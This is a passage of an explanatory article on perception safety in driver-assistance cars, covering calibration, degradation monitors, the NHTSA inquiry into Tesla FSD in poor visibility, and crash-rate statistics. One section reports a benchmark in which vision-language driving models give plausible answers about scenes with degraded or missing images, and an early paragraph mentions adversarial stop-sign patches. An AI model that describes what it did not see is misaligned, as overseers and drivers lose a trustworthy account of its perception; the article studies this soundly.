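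The trial shows that an authority could set a pass mark for deception as it can for rain. Alagarswamy and colleagues consider tests with physical attacks more important than tests with digital ones. An authority would also have to decide which part of the approval these tests belong to. Abrecht and colleagues treat an adversarial patch on a stop sign as a triggering condition, like low sun, which would place it in the SOTIF analysis. If the maker's security team regards the patch as a perception problem and its safety team regards it as an attack, both might leave it untested.

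## Whether a car can tell when its cameras cannot see

A car can avoid a crash in fog or low sun if it detects in time that its cameras no longer see well enough, because it can then slow down, stop or warn the driver. This detection, called degradation detection, is the subject of a US investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system that covers nine crashes and about 3.2 million vehicles. A car can check the network's uncertainty about its answers or the quality of the pictures, but either check can miss a problem.

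### Confidence and calibration

A detector is well calibrated if about 80% of the boxes with a confidence score near 0.8 are correct, about 60% of those near 0.6, and so on. To check this, a tester sorts the boxes into groups by score and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct boxes. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

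ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub> / N) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of boxes in group b and N is the total. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 pedestrian boxes from clear days and 1,000 from fog.

| Average confidence | Clear: boxes | Clear: correct | Clear: gap | Fog: boxes | Fog: correct | Fog: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 200 | 53% | 0.02 | 400 | 35% | 0.20 |
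| 0.75 | 300 | 73% | 0.02 | 350 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 94% | 0.01 | 250 | 80% | 0.15 |

In clear weather, the error is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.015. In fog, the same calculation gives 0.205. If a planner relies on boxes with a confidence of 0.95, about one in 17 of them would be wrong in clear weather and one in five in fog.

Engineers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before softmax turns them into probabilities. For the sofa pixel in the earlier example, dividing the raw scores by 2 lowers the probability of road from 94% to 74%, but road remains the most probable class. Engineers choose the constant that works best on a set of labelled images. If those images show clear weather, the car will use a constant chosen for clear weather even in fog.

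Expected calibration error also leaves out missed people, because a pedestrian without a box has no confidence score. A detector could miss 300 of 1,000 pedestrians in fog and still have an error near zero if its scores for the other 700 were accurate. Scores can also be well calibrated without helping to separate correct boxes from wrong ones. If a detector gives every box a score of 0.7 and 70% of the boxes are correct, its calibration error is zero.

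### Ensembles, dropout sampling and conformal prediction

An ensemble is a group of networks, often about five, that engineers train separately from different random starting points. The car runs all of them on each frame, averages their outputs and uses the spread as a measure of doubt. Suppose five networks give a shape at the roadside probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 of being a person. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.26. If all five gave 0.6, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be zero. A wide spread suggests the training data were not enough to determine what such a shape is, whereas agreement on 0.6 suggests the image is ambiguous.

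Five networks need about five times as much computing power as one, and they may still agree when they are wrong. For example, if engineers trained all five on the same clear-weather images, all five may classify a pedestrian in fog as background.

Dropout sampling gets a spread of answers from one network by running it several times on the same frame, each time with a different random selection of its internal units switched off. Twenty consecutive 10-millisecond runs take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels six metres. This method has no guarantee either, and its answers tend to vary less than those of separately trained networks because every run uses most of the same weights.

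Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared such methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), mainly on networks that classify whole images. As they corrupted the images more heavily, calibration got worse with every method. Ensembles generally held up best. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images but was much less useful on corrupted ones.

Conformal prediction puts a range around a network's estimate, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the range contains the true value. Suppose engineers compare a network's distance estimates with the true distances of 99 pedestrians and sort the errors by size. To cover 90% of future cases, they take the 90th smallest error, since 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that error is 3 metres, the car reports an estimate of 30 metres as a range of 27 to 33 metres. The range will contain the true distance with a probability of at least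 90%, provided that the new pedestrian comes from the same mix of conditions as the 99. This holds even for a poor network, though its ranges will be wider.

The guarantee is an average over that mix. If nine in ten encounters happen by day, the ranges could be right for 95% of pedestrians by day and only 45% at night, and the average would still be 90%. Engineers can calibrate the ranges separately for day and night if they have enough examples of each. The guarantee no longer applies in fog that the 99 cases did not include, but the car still reports the same 3 metres. Some versions widen the range after errors, but they need the true distance afterwards, which a car never gets for a pedestrian it did not detect.

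### Doubt about the picture itself

These methods all measure uncertainty about an output, whereas an image-quality monitor estimates whether the picture is good enough to use, regardless of what the detector found in it. Such a monitor gives no warning about a sharp, sunny picture of a sofa in the road, although the detector may be badly wrong. In thickening fog, the detector may still give a nearby lorry a score of 0.95 after it has stopped finding pedestrians further away. Its average confidence can stay high because the hardest objects are no longer detected and so are not counted in the average.

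In a 2026 study, Aher built a monitor that works from a single camera image. A small network estimates the severity, from 0 to 1, of twelve kinds of degradation, including fog, glare, motion blur and a blocked lens. It learned them from KITTI driving images that software had degraded by a known amount, since real driving images rarely come with such measurements. A formula then combines the severities into a health index:

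H = Π<sub>i</sub> (1 − s<sub>i</sub>)<sup>w<sub>i</sub></sup>

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the severity of degradation i and w<sub>i</sub> is a weight for how dangerous it is. A blocked lens has the highest weight, 1.84, and image compression the lowest, 0.76. At a severity of 0.3, a blocked lens gives an index of 0.7<sup>1.84</sup> = 0.52, while compression gives 0.76. Because the formula multiplies the terms, one severe problem is enough to make the index low. Aher calls an index below 0.9 "degraded", and the car might then leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead. Below 0.6 it is "critical", and the car might warn the driver or stop safely.

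Aher tested whether the warning comes early enough by degrading the test images in severity steps of 0.1 and running a separate object detector, YOLOv8, on each version. Aher counted the detector as failed once its average precision had fallen by 20%, and the monitor as warning once its index fell below 0.8. The lead is the difference in severity between these two points.

| Degradation | Lead before the detector failed | Correlation between index and detector score |
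|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Snow | 0.7 | 0.93 |
| Fog | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Blocked lens | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Low light | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Motion blur | 0.1 | 0.98 |

The average lead was 0.47. A simpler check, which measured how far an image's features were from those of clean images, had a lead of 0.19. The detector's average confidence followed its accuracy closely (correlation 0.90) but gave no warning before the failure point. These results support monitoring the image separately from the detector's confidence.

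The result for compression is doubtful, however. Severity runs from 0 to 1, so a lead of 0.9 means the monitor warned at a severity of 0.1 or less. Aher's formula gives such an image a health of at least 0.92, well above the warning threshold, so the long lead came from an error in the monitor's estimate. The average lead without compression is 0.40.

The monitor also warned in the other five conditions, including glare, although the detector never lost 20% of its score in any of them. Some of these warnings may be needless. But the score is averaged over all objects, so it may barely fall when glare hides a pedestrian the car needs to avoid. The same problem partly explains the low correlation of 0.25 for a blocked lens, because dirt affects the score only if it covers a labelled object.

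The time that a lead measured in severity gives the driver depends on how fast the severity rises. If fog thickens steadily from nothing to full severity in a minute, a lead of 0.5 gives the driver 30 seconds. If the car leaves a tunnel and faces a low sun, glare can go from nothing to severe within a few frames, and the same lead gives almost no time.

There is less evidence from real weather. On a set of real images that it was not trained on, the monitor recognised fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%. This result does not show whether the monitor's index predicts when a detector will fail. Aher notes that testing this would require measuring visibility, dirt on the lens, light and detection performance together. The monitor also processes each frame separately, so it cannot use the fact that dirt stays in the same place while the scene moves. It is fast enough to use,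 taking 2.3 milliseconds per image on a powerful desktop graphics card.

False warnings could be a greater obstacle to using such a monitor. Suppose the cameras are dangerously impaired in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and a monitor detects 95% of those minutes but also warns in 1% of the others. In 1,000 minutes, it gives about one justified warning and ten false ones. Drivers may learn to ignore it, and if the maker raises the warning threshold to reduce false warnings, the monitor will miss more of the real cases.

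A car can also compare several networks with one another. The system built by Aslam and colleagues excludes a perception network whose output deviates too far from the rest. Any alarm also starts a recording for later training. Problems the car cannot resolve go to a human operator, who can see the camera and lidar data and stop the car remotely. But if fog hides a stopped car from every camera, the camera networks may all classify the road as empty, and comparing them will not raise an alarm.

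When a tracked vehicle suddenly disappears, this can indicate a problem with the cameras. If the tracker has followed a lorry 40 metres ahead for ten seconds and the lorry vanishes from one frame to the next, a camera problem is more likely than the lorry actually being gone. A car can check for this without any extra sensor, but the check cannot help with a vehicle that the cameras never detected, which radar might still pick up.

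### Answers without a picture

Some driving models combine vision with language and can answer questions such as "What should the car do next?" Developers hope these answers will make the models easier to check. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers depend on the camera images. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-and-answer pairs about perceiving the scene, predicting what other road users will do, planning, and describing the car's behaviour. The team tested 12 models in 17 settings: with clear images, with 15 kinds of degraded image, and with no image.

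The models often gave plausible answers even when the images were badly degraded or missing, drawing on general knowledge and clues in the question. Some scored about as well without a picture as with one. For example, a model can answer "Slow down and watch for pedestrians" without seeing the junction, because that is reasonable advice at almost any junction. The models were more likely to acknowledge that an image was degraded when the question mentioned it. A car cannot rely on being given that hint, because something would first have to detect the degradation.

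These tests show that a model's fluent explanation is weak evidence that it saw what it describes. They only involved answering questions, so they do not show that a car would keep driving if its cameras went blank. An authority could easily repeat the test by replacing a system's images with blank ones and checking whether it reports that it cannot see.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) was in a fatal crash in poor visibility. Tesla reported the crash to the US regulator, NHTSA, seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and the next day began work on an update to how the system detects degraded camera visibility. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after finding four reported FSD crashes in poor visibility. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says the car killed a pedestrian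 in one of them.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) concerned FSD's ability to detect and respond to hazards in poor visibility. The agency's later papers focus on a narrower alleged defect: that the degradation detection fails to detect when poor visibility has impaired the system and to warn the driver appropriately. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver is supposed to take over when it can't cope, which works only if the driver knows or can see that they need to.

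When the evaluation ended on 18 March 2026, it had recorded nine crashes, one of which caused a death and another an injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers had also revealed more crashes in which the warning was late or absent. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

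Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the updated degradation detection might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. It did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, or that it might have affected the other six. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had kept it from identifying all such crashes uniformly. The agency believes that this may have led to under-reporting.

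On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The estimated number of vehicles rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754 when the agency extended the scope to later model years. In the document that opened the analysis, NHTSA extended its concern to the degradation detection "both as originally deployed and later updated". The agency was also examining six more recent incidents that might be related.

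Nine crashes are too few to show how often the warnings fail, and the agency found them because something had gone wrong. The file has no count of how often FSD recognised fog and handed control back to the driver in good time. Still, the warning was repeatedly absent or late in the same crashes in which the cameras lost the vehicle ahead, and a random lapse in detection would not explain that. It seems more likely that the detection and the check on it can fail together, which is a risk whenever both depend on the same images.

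A driver's view can differ from a camera's, so drivers may need a warning when the cameras cannot see, even though they can see fog and low sun for themselves. Electrek describes condensation between a Tesla camera's lens and its outer cover, which a driver would notice only by opening the camera feed. A driver who has watched the system cope with light fog ten times also has no obvious way of knowing that it will fail the eleventh time.

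### What the regulator wants to know

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. Together they amount to a list of the evidence an authority would need to judge whether a camera system detects its own limits.

| What NHTSA asked for | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear light, fog, smoke and glare | How fast the car can safely travel in each |
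| The delays between an obscured view, its recognition, the alert and the system's disengagement | Whether the driver has time to act |
| Conditions that the system cannot recognise | Where no warning will come |
| Correct, false and missed detections of poor visibility, and the number of training images with fog, glare and dust | How reliable the warning is |
| The alerts before each crash, and the time from the last one to the impact | Whether the warnings came too late |
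| Distance driven each month in each driving mode | How common such crashes are |

The first row can be used to calculate a speed limit. If a system detects a stopped car from 50 metres in fog, reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop in time from up to about 83 km/h. If it relies on a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, the limit is about 65 km/h. An authority that had these distances could check whether the car slows to the calculated limit. NHTSA asked for separate distances for detecting and classifying an object, because a system may detect an object well before it can distinguish a lorry from a bridge.

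The delays in the second row can leave a driver too little distance to stop. At 110 km/h (30.6 metres a second), a car travels about 92 metres during a three-second warning. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 46 metres before braking starts. It then needs another 67 metres to stop at the same rate of braking, for a total of 113. If a stopped vehicle is 92 metres ahead when the warning begins, the car hits it at about 62 km/h.

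Recognising the problem takes time too. Suppose a bank of dust hides a stopped car 150 metres ahead, and the system needs one second to recognise the dust and another half-second to alert the driver. The car travels 46 metres in that time. Even if the driver then reacts normally, the remaining 104 metres are not enough to stop in, and the car hits the stopped one at about 39 km/h. NHTSA therefore asked for each delay separately, and for any braking or steering the car does before the system disengages. Slowing down as soon as the system detects possible dust would give the driver more time, with little drawback.

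A driverless car has no one to warn, so it can only slow down or stop. NHTSA's letter concerns only the supervised system. The detection distances would matter at least as much for a driverless system, but questions about chimes and reaction times would not apply.

It is harder for a maker to list the conditions its system cannot recognise, since it can list only those it has discovered. But even an incomplete list would be useful. If Tesla knew that its system did not recognise thin dust, for example, it could tell drivers, and an authority could test whether the car kept going at full speed. The letter defines reduced visibility as a condition the car cannot clear. This leaves out ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with. The letter also notes that adjusting the exposure may deal with light shining into the camera.

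Several of NHTSA's requests concern the driver. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and what studies Tesla had made of the effect on drivers. Tesla might have had a good reason, because people learn to ignore a loud alarm that is usually false. The agency also asked whether drivers can swipe alerts away, and which changes Tesla had made since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility. For each change, it asked for the counts of false and missed detections, which would show whether Tesla made the car smoother but also made it miss more real obstructions.

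NHTSA also listed public statements that may lead drivers to expect too much of the system. When someone wrote that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla posted that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". The agency asked whether each statement matched the system's capabilities as designed and as tested. A driver who believes such posts has less reason to watch the road in the conditions where the cameras are weakest.

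### "Radar Saves Us" and photon counting

Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us" in its response to the first information request. The agency considers it particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It asked Tesla for the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments behind the document, and to explain how the document relates to any design change. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw radar as a safeguard, but it is not evidence of the test results.

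The alleged defect is the failure to detect a degraded view and warn of it. Tesla could in principle correct that without adding a sensor, through better monitoring, clearer alerts and lower speeds. Electrek (2026) interprets the request as aimed directly at Tesla's decision to remove radar, and it may well be. The case for radar would be stronger if the records showed that radar had kept track of vehicles the cameras lost in conditions like those of the nine crashes.

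Tesla's main technical answer to glare is what it calls direct photon counting. According to NHTSA, the company said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the network works from the sensor's raw readings instead of a finished picture. If the raw readings have 4,096 brightness levels and the picture has 256, readings of 3,000 and 3,007 can become the same shade. A network that receives the raw readings can still distinguish them, which might help it find a dark figure against a bright sky.

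"Eliminates" is nevertheless a strong word, because detail that a low sun has washed out in every exposure is lost before any software runs. Raw readings also cannot restore light that fog or dust has scattered on its way to the camera, or show what lies behind dirt on the windscreen. The method may greatly reduce glare but do little for the other conditions in the investigation.

NHTSA asked Tesla for a technical description of photon counting, all results from testing it in poor visibility, and the hardware and software versions that use it. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed its degradation update or which cars had received it. For each crash, Tesla must report whether the car had photon counting at the time. Tesla must also assess whether photon counting would have improved detection and the car's response, or explain why it cannot make that assessment.

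Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for completing eight of the 24 answers, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the driver alerts. The answers on detection distances, delays and unrecognisable conditions were still due on 12 August. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a public reply, a recall or a decision to close the case.

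Tesla may have answered in confidence. It claimed confidentiality for all of an earlier response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version of that response exists. If the agency also keeps the detection distances confidential, drivers and outside researchers will be unable to check how fast these cars can safely enter fog. Electrek reports that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which in this case would mean by September 2027.

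## Whether test scores and accident-free kilometres measure safety

A vision model can score 98.6% for people in a street scene and still miss a child in the car's path. Similarly, even after 24 million kilometres without a serious incident, it can be unclear whether a fleet kills more people than human drivers do.

### Small figures and brief misses

A model that misses a child can score higher on intersection over union than one that finds everyone. Suppose an adult stands 5 metres from the camera and a child 30 metres away. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the adult is 340 pixels tall and about 100 wide, and the child is 40 pixels tall and about 12 wide. Treated as rectangles, the adult covers 34,000 pixels and the child 480. A model that marks the adult perfectly but misses the child has an intersection over union of 34,000 / 34,480 = 98.6% for "person". A model that finds both but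 marks the adult one pixel too narrow on each side scores 98.0%.

Detection scores count each person once, whatever their size, but like segmentation scores they do not reflect where the person stands or how long a miss lasts. At 30 frames a second, a camera takes 108,000 frames an hour. If a pedestrian is always in view and the detector misses them in one frame in 10,000, it misses them in about 11 frames an hour.

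Those 11 misses matter if they fall in a row, since a tracker can bridge only short gaps. If the misses are independent, three in a row happen about once in nine million hours. But suppose that after each miss, the detector has a 90% chance of missing the next frame too. The 11 misses then form about one run an hour, averaging ten frames. Nearly a quarter of these runs last at least half a second, so the car would lose a pedestrian for that long about once every four hours. At 50 km/h, it travels seven metres in half a second.

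A detector can have the same miss rate per frame whether its misses are scattered or come in runs. Runs are closer to real driving, because neighbouring frames usually show the same person in the same coat against the same glare. SMIRK's misses came in runs even in a simple simulator. An authority can therefore learn very little from a miss rate without the lengths of the runs.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

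Developers can also give errors different weights. Suppose a car at 50 km/h misses three people in the same frame.

| Missed person | Pixels | Time to collision | What the planner would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on the pavement, 10 m away | 8,500 | None | Nothing |
| Child in the lane, 30 m away | 480 | 2.2 s | Brake hard |
| Adult in the lane, 90 m away | About 100 | 6.5 s | Ease off |

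A pixel score penalises missing the adult on the pavement most, although that miss is harmless. Weighting each miss by 1 divided by the distance still counts this adult three times as much as the child, because the adult is nearest. Weighting by 1 divided by the time to collision takes the car's speed and path into account, and gives the child a weight of 0.46, the distant adult 0.15 and the adult on the pavement zero. However, the zero weight depends on a prediction that the adult will stay on the pavement.

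A planner-based measure scores detection errors by their effect on the car's plan. The tester runs the car's planner twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compares the two plans. An error that leaves the plan unchanged carries no penalty, while one that cancels an emergency stop carries a large one. However, the result also depends on the planner. A poor detector would score well with a planner that hardly reacts to pedestrians, and an authority could not fairly compare detectors from makers with different planners. An end-to-end model may not have a separate planner to run.

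### Errors injected into a simulated car

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences of errors directly by falsifying the list of vehicles that a simulated car's perception passes to its control program. The study needed no model of the camera, because the control program receives the same wrong list whatever caused the error.

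In each simulation, the car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. The control program looked for a gap and adjusted the car's speed to reach it. There were 8,695 simulations with only ordinary sensor noise and 9,661 in which one of six errors could occur, with a probability between 1% and 50%. For half of the settings, a single random draw at the start decided whether the error was present for the whole run. For the other half, a new draw every 14.5 milliseconds decided whether it was present, so it could come and go during the run.

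| Error | Odds of a collision, compared with no added error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.2 times | 3.9–6.9 |
| Part of the view is blind | 4.9 times | 3.7–6.5 |
| Positions are rotated | 2.5 times | 1.9–3.3 |
| A phantom vehicle appears | 2.2 times | 1.5–3.2 |
| Information arrives late | 1.8 times | 1.1–2.8 |
| Distances are wrong | 1.5 times | 0.7–2.7 |

The odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one. They were only about 0.01 when no error was added, so five times the odds means about five times as many collisions.

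The size of an error was a poor predictor of its danger. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but rotating them equally far to the left had no clear effect, probably because of the direction the traffic came from. Hiding or inventing the first car in the row raised the odds sixfold, while doing the same with the third car lowered them. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. A score that gives errors of the same size equal weight would not reflect these differences.

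Lasting errors raised the odds 3.9-fold and intermittent ones 2.3-fold. The real difference is probably larger, because the draw at the start left about 82% of the "lasting" runs without any error. This supports the point that errors in consecutive frames do more harm than scattered ones.

The study also reports that the errors reduced the car's smallest distance from other traffic from 8.6 to 7.0 metres on average, but the errors alone cannot explain this. Only about 18% of the runs set up to have a lasting error had one. Even if the distance had shrunk to zero in all of those, the average would have fallen by 1.57 metres, yet it fell by 1.73, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results look sounder because they change with the probability of an error. At 1% or 5%, collisions were no more common than without errors, and at 50% the odds were 8.5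 times as high. But the experiment covers one junction, one simple control program and no pedestrians, so the ranking of errors could differ for another car.

### Needless braking and missed obstacles

Drivers notice a false detection when the car brakes hard on an empty road. In 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in an estimated 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, after about 300 reports. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) says the agency closed it on 2 July 2026, the same day it sent Tesla its questions about poor visibility. Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to deal with the braking. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA also found that the cars stayed in their lanes and did not slow enough for the vehicle behind to hit them.

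The decision looks reasonable for the hazard the agency was investigating. But fewer complaints about braking don't show that the cars detect obstacles better, because a developer can reduce needless braking by raising the confidence threshold for braking. Suppose a car meets 20 real emergencies in 100,000 km. With a low threshold, it misses 1% of them and brakes needlessly 100 times. With a higher one, it misses 3% and brakes needlessly ten times. Drivers would report a large improvement, even though the expected number of missed emergencies would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. That increase is too small for any of them to notice.

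There is no evidence that Tesla made this trade, but complaint counts could not have revealed it. *The multidimensional complexity of Safety Assurance applied to Computer Vision* (Ibanez-Guzman, 2022) likewise notes that field trials of pedestrian detection can reveal false alarms, but that finding the misses is a major challenge. To find them, a developer has to review recordings in which the car did nothing.

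### How far a car must drive to prove something

ISO 21448 treats needless braking as a hazard too, and includes a calculation of how far a maker must drive to show that it is rare enough. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) starts from the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, in which the system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions.

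The calculation assumes that events occur independently at a constant average rate of r per kilometre. The chance of driving d kilometres without one is then e<sup>−rd</sup>. If the true rate were so high that this chance was only 5%, an event-free drive would be a surprising piece of luck:

e<sup>−rd</sup> = 0.05, so rd = ln 20 ≈ 3

After d kilometres without an event, the maker can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/d. The required distance depends heavily on the confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard's example uses only 67% confidence, which requires 1.1/r event-free kilometres to show that the rate is below r, whereas 99% requires 4.6/r.

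One event during the test raises the distance needed for 95% confidence from 3/r to about 4.7/r. The maker must also decide beforehand how many events it will allow. If it keeps driving after each failure until the results meet the requirement, an unsafe car gets extra chances to pass.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this calculation to the US road death rate, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles (443 million km), without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. Aslam and colleagues cite 6.62 billion km for validating automated motorway driving.

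The Dutch fleet has driven far less than such distances. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, nearly 40,000 Teslas drove about 24 million km in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents". With 95% confidence, this puts the rate of relevant incidents below 3 per 24 million km, or one per 8 million km. Ibanez-Guzman puts deaths on EU roads at one per 81 million km, and the American rate that RAND used is equivalent to one per 148 million km. Both figures are several years old, but no plausible update would bring them near 8 million. The fleet would have to drive about ten times as far for the bound to match even the EU rate, so the Dutch distance cannot show whether the system causes more or fewer deaths.

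On 30 November, San Vicente (2026) reported in *« Pas d'incidents pertinents »* that RDW had still not had to intervene over a relevant incident. The cars must have driven much further by then, but the 24 million km figure dates from June, and tightening the bound requires a newer one.

"Event-free" also depends on which events count. EVWire (2026) reports that Tesla itself counted three collisions in 23.6 million km between 10 April and 5 June, and called this 3.5 times fewer than in manual driving on Dutch roads. With only three collisions, chance alone would leave a 95% range from about 1.2 to 17 times fewer, even if the rate for manual driving were known exactly. Vasquez, in *The Netherlands Data Is Compelling — and Full of Holes*, adds that 16.6 million of those kilometres were on motorways and had no collisions, so all three happened in the other 7 million km, a rate of one per 2.3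 million km.

### What Tesla compares with what

Crash risk differs between roads, so a kilometre on one road can't be treated as equal to a kilometre on another. Suppose a system and a human driver are equally good, and both crash once per 5 million km on motorways and once per million km in town. If the system does 90% of its driving on motorways and the human does 50%, the system averages 3.6 million km between crashes and the human 1.7 million. The system looks twice as safe only because people use it mostly on motorways.

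Electrek reports that Tesla's most prominent figure is one major collision per 5.3 million miles with supervised FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives Tesla's figures for its own cars driven manually. The figures come from slightly different dates, but the choice of comparison group clearly affects the result.

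| Compared with | Miles per major collision | Apparent advantage of FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Average American driver | 660,000 | 8.0 times |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |

Most of the eightfold advantage disappears in a comparison with a modern Tesla that has automatic braking and other active safety features. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the self-driving safety researcher Philip Koopman made the same comparison using Tesla's November 2025 figures and found an advantage of at most 1.8 times. He also notes that the average American car is more than 12 years old.

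The American average has other problems. Tesla says it divides all miles driven in the United States by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one car had to be towed. For its own cars, it mostly counts crashes that set off an airbag or similar device. Koopman objects that many towed cars had no airbag deployment, as do two senators in a letter released by the Office of Senator Markey. If half of them had none, this difference alone would double Tesla's apparent advantage. The government data also do not separate motorways from other roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla split the national average using the ratio in its own manually driven fleet.

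Another dispute is over who was driving. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rules use 30 seconds. If FSD heads for a barrier and the driver takes control six seconds before impact, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD and may count it against manual driving.

Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence for European approval, makes a better comparison by separating types of road. Major collisions were 69% rarer with FSD on main roads, 50% rarer on urban connecting roads and 40% rarer on local streets than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The advantage is smallest on local streets, where a car is likely to meet children and cyclists.

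Tesla concedes on the same dashboard that its fleet comparisons do not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers may choose when to use the system. If people drive manually in conditions twice as dangerous, that alone would produce a 50% difference. Koopman expects such a bias because FSD reportedly switches off in sun glare, which leaves the hardest miles to humans. He concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving. Reuters consulted 11 traffic-safety researchers about the statistics that Tesla gave European regulators, and ten were critical (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*).

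NHTSA cannot compare crash rates using its own data because companies have to report crashes but not how many miles their cars have driven. The senators also write that Tesla is the only company that regularly hides the details of its reported crashes from the public.

Tesla's robotaxis have a much worse crash record than its supervised cars. Fortune (2026) counted 14 robotaxi crashes in about 800,000 miles in Austin, or one per 57,000 miles, while Tesla gives 229,000 miles between minor collisions for an average driver. Because 14 crashes is a small sample, the robotaxis' true figure could be anywhere from about 34,000 to 105,000 miles. The gap overstates the difference in safety, because robotaxi operators must report even slight contact and Tesla's other figures omit many minor impacts. It still suggests that the supervised figures should not be used to predict how safe the cars would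 be without a driver.

### Waymo's comparison

Waymo avoids the biggest problem in Tesla's figures by counting only miles without a human driver, 271.3 million of them up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with police records from the counties where it operates, adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
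|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human injury rate includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear of. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would still be 74%. The other two rows have no such correction. The serious category is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. This category also depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time.

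The certainty of the comparison between Waymo and human drivers depends mainly on the number of crashes and the size of the difference. Waymo's share of national mileage has almost no effect. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, therefore makes a weak argument when it objects that Waymo has driven only about 0.004% of the distance Americans cover in a year (reported by The Verge Today). Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are inside to get hurt, but that cannot explain why Waymo had only seven crashes that injured pedestrians when human drivers would have had 93.

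Other limits of the comparison are more serious. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and its cities have hardly any snow. The human drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars, so the figures do not show that Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car. The Center for Auto Safety's *Tesla's safety claims under scrutiny* (2026) disputes the company's "10x safer" claim and says its research has a conflict of interest. Waymo carried out the comparison itself, but journals have reviewed its methods, and outsiders can check the crashes against public reports.

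Waymo's total is also close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation. However, that calculation requires no deaths, and Waymo's comparison does not provide a death rate because it combines deaths with serious injuries.

### After a software update

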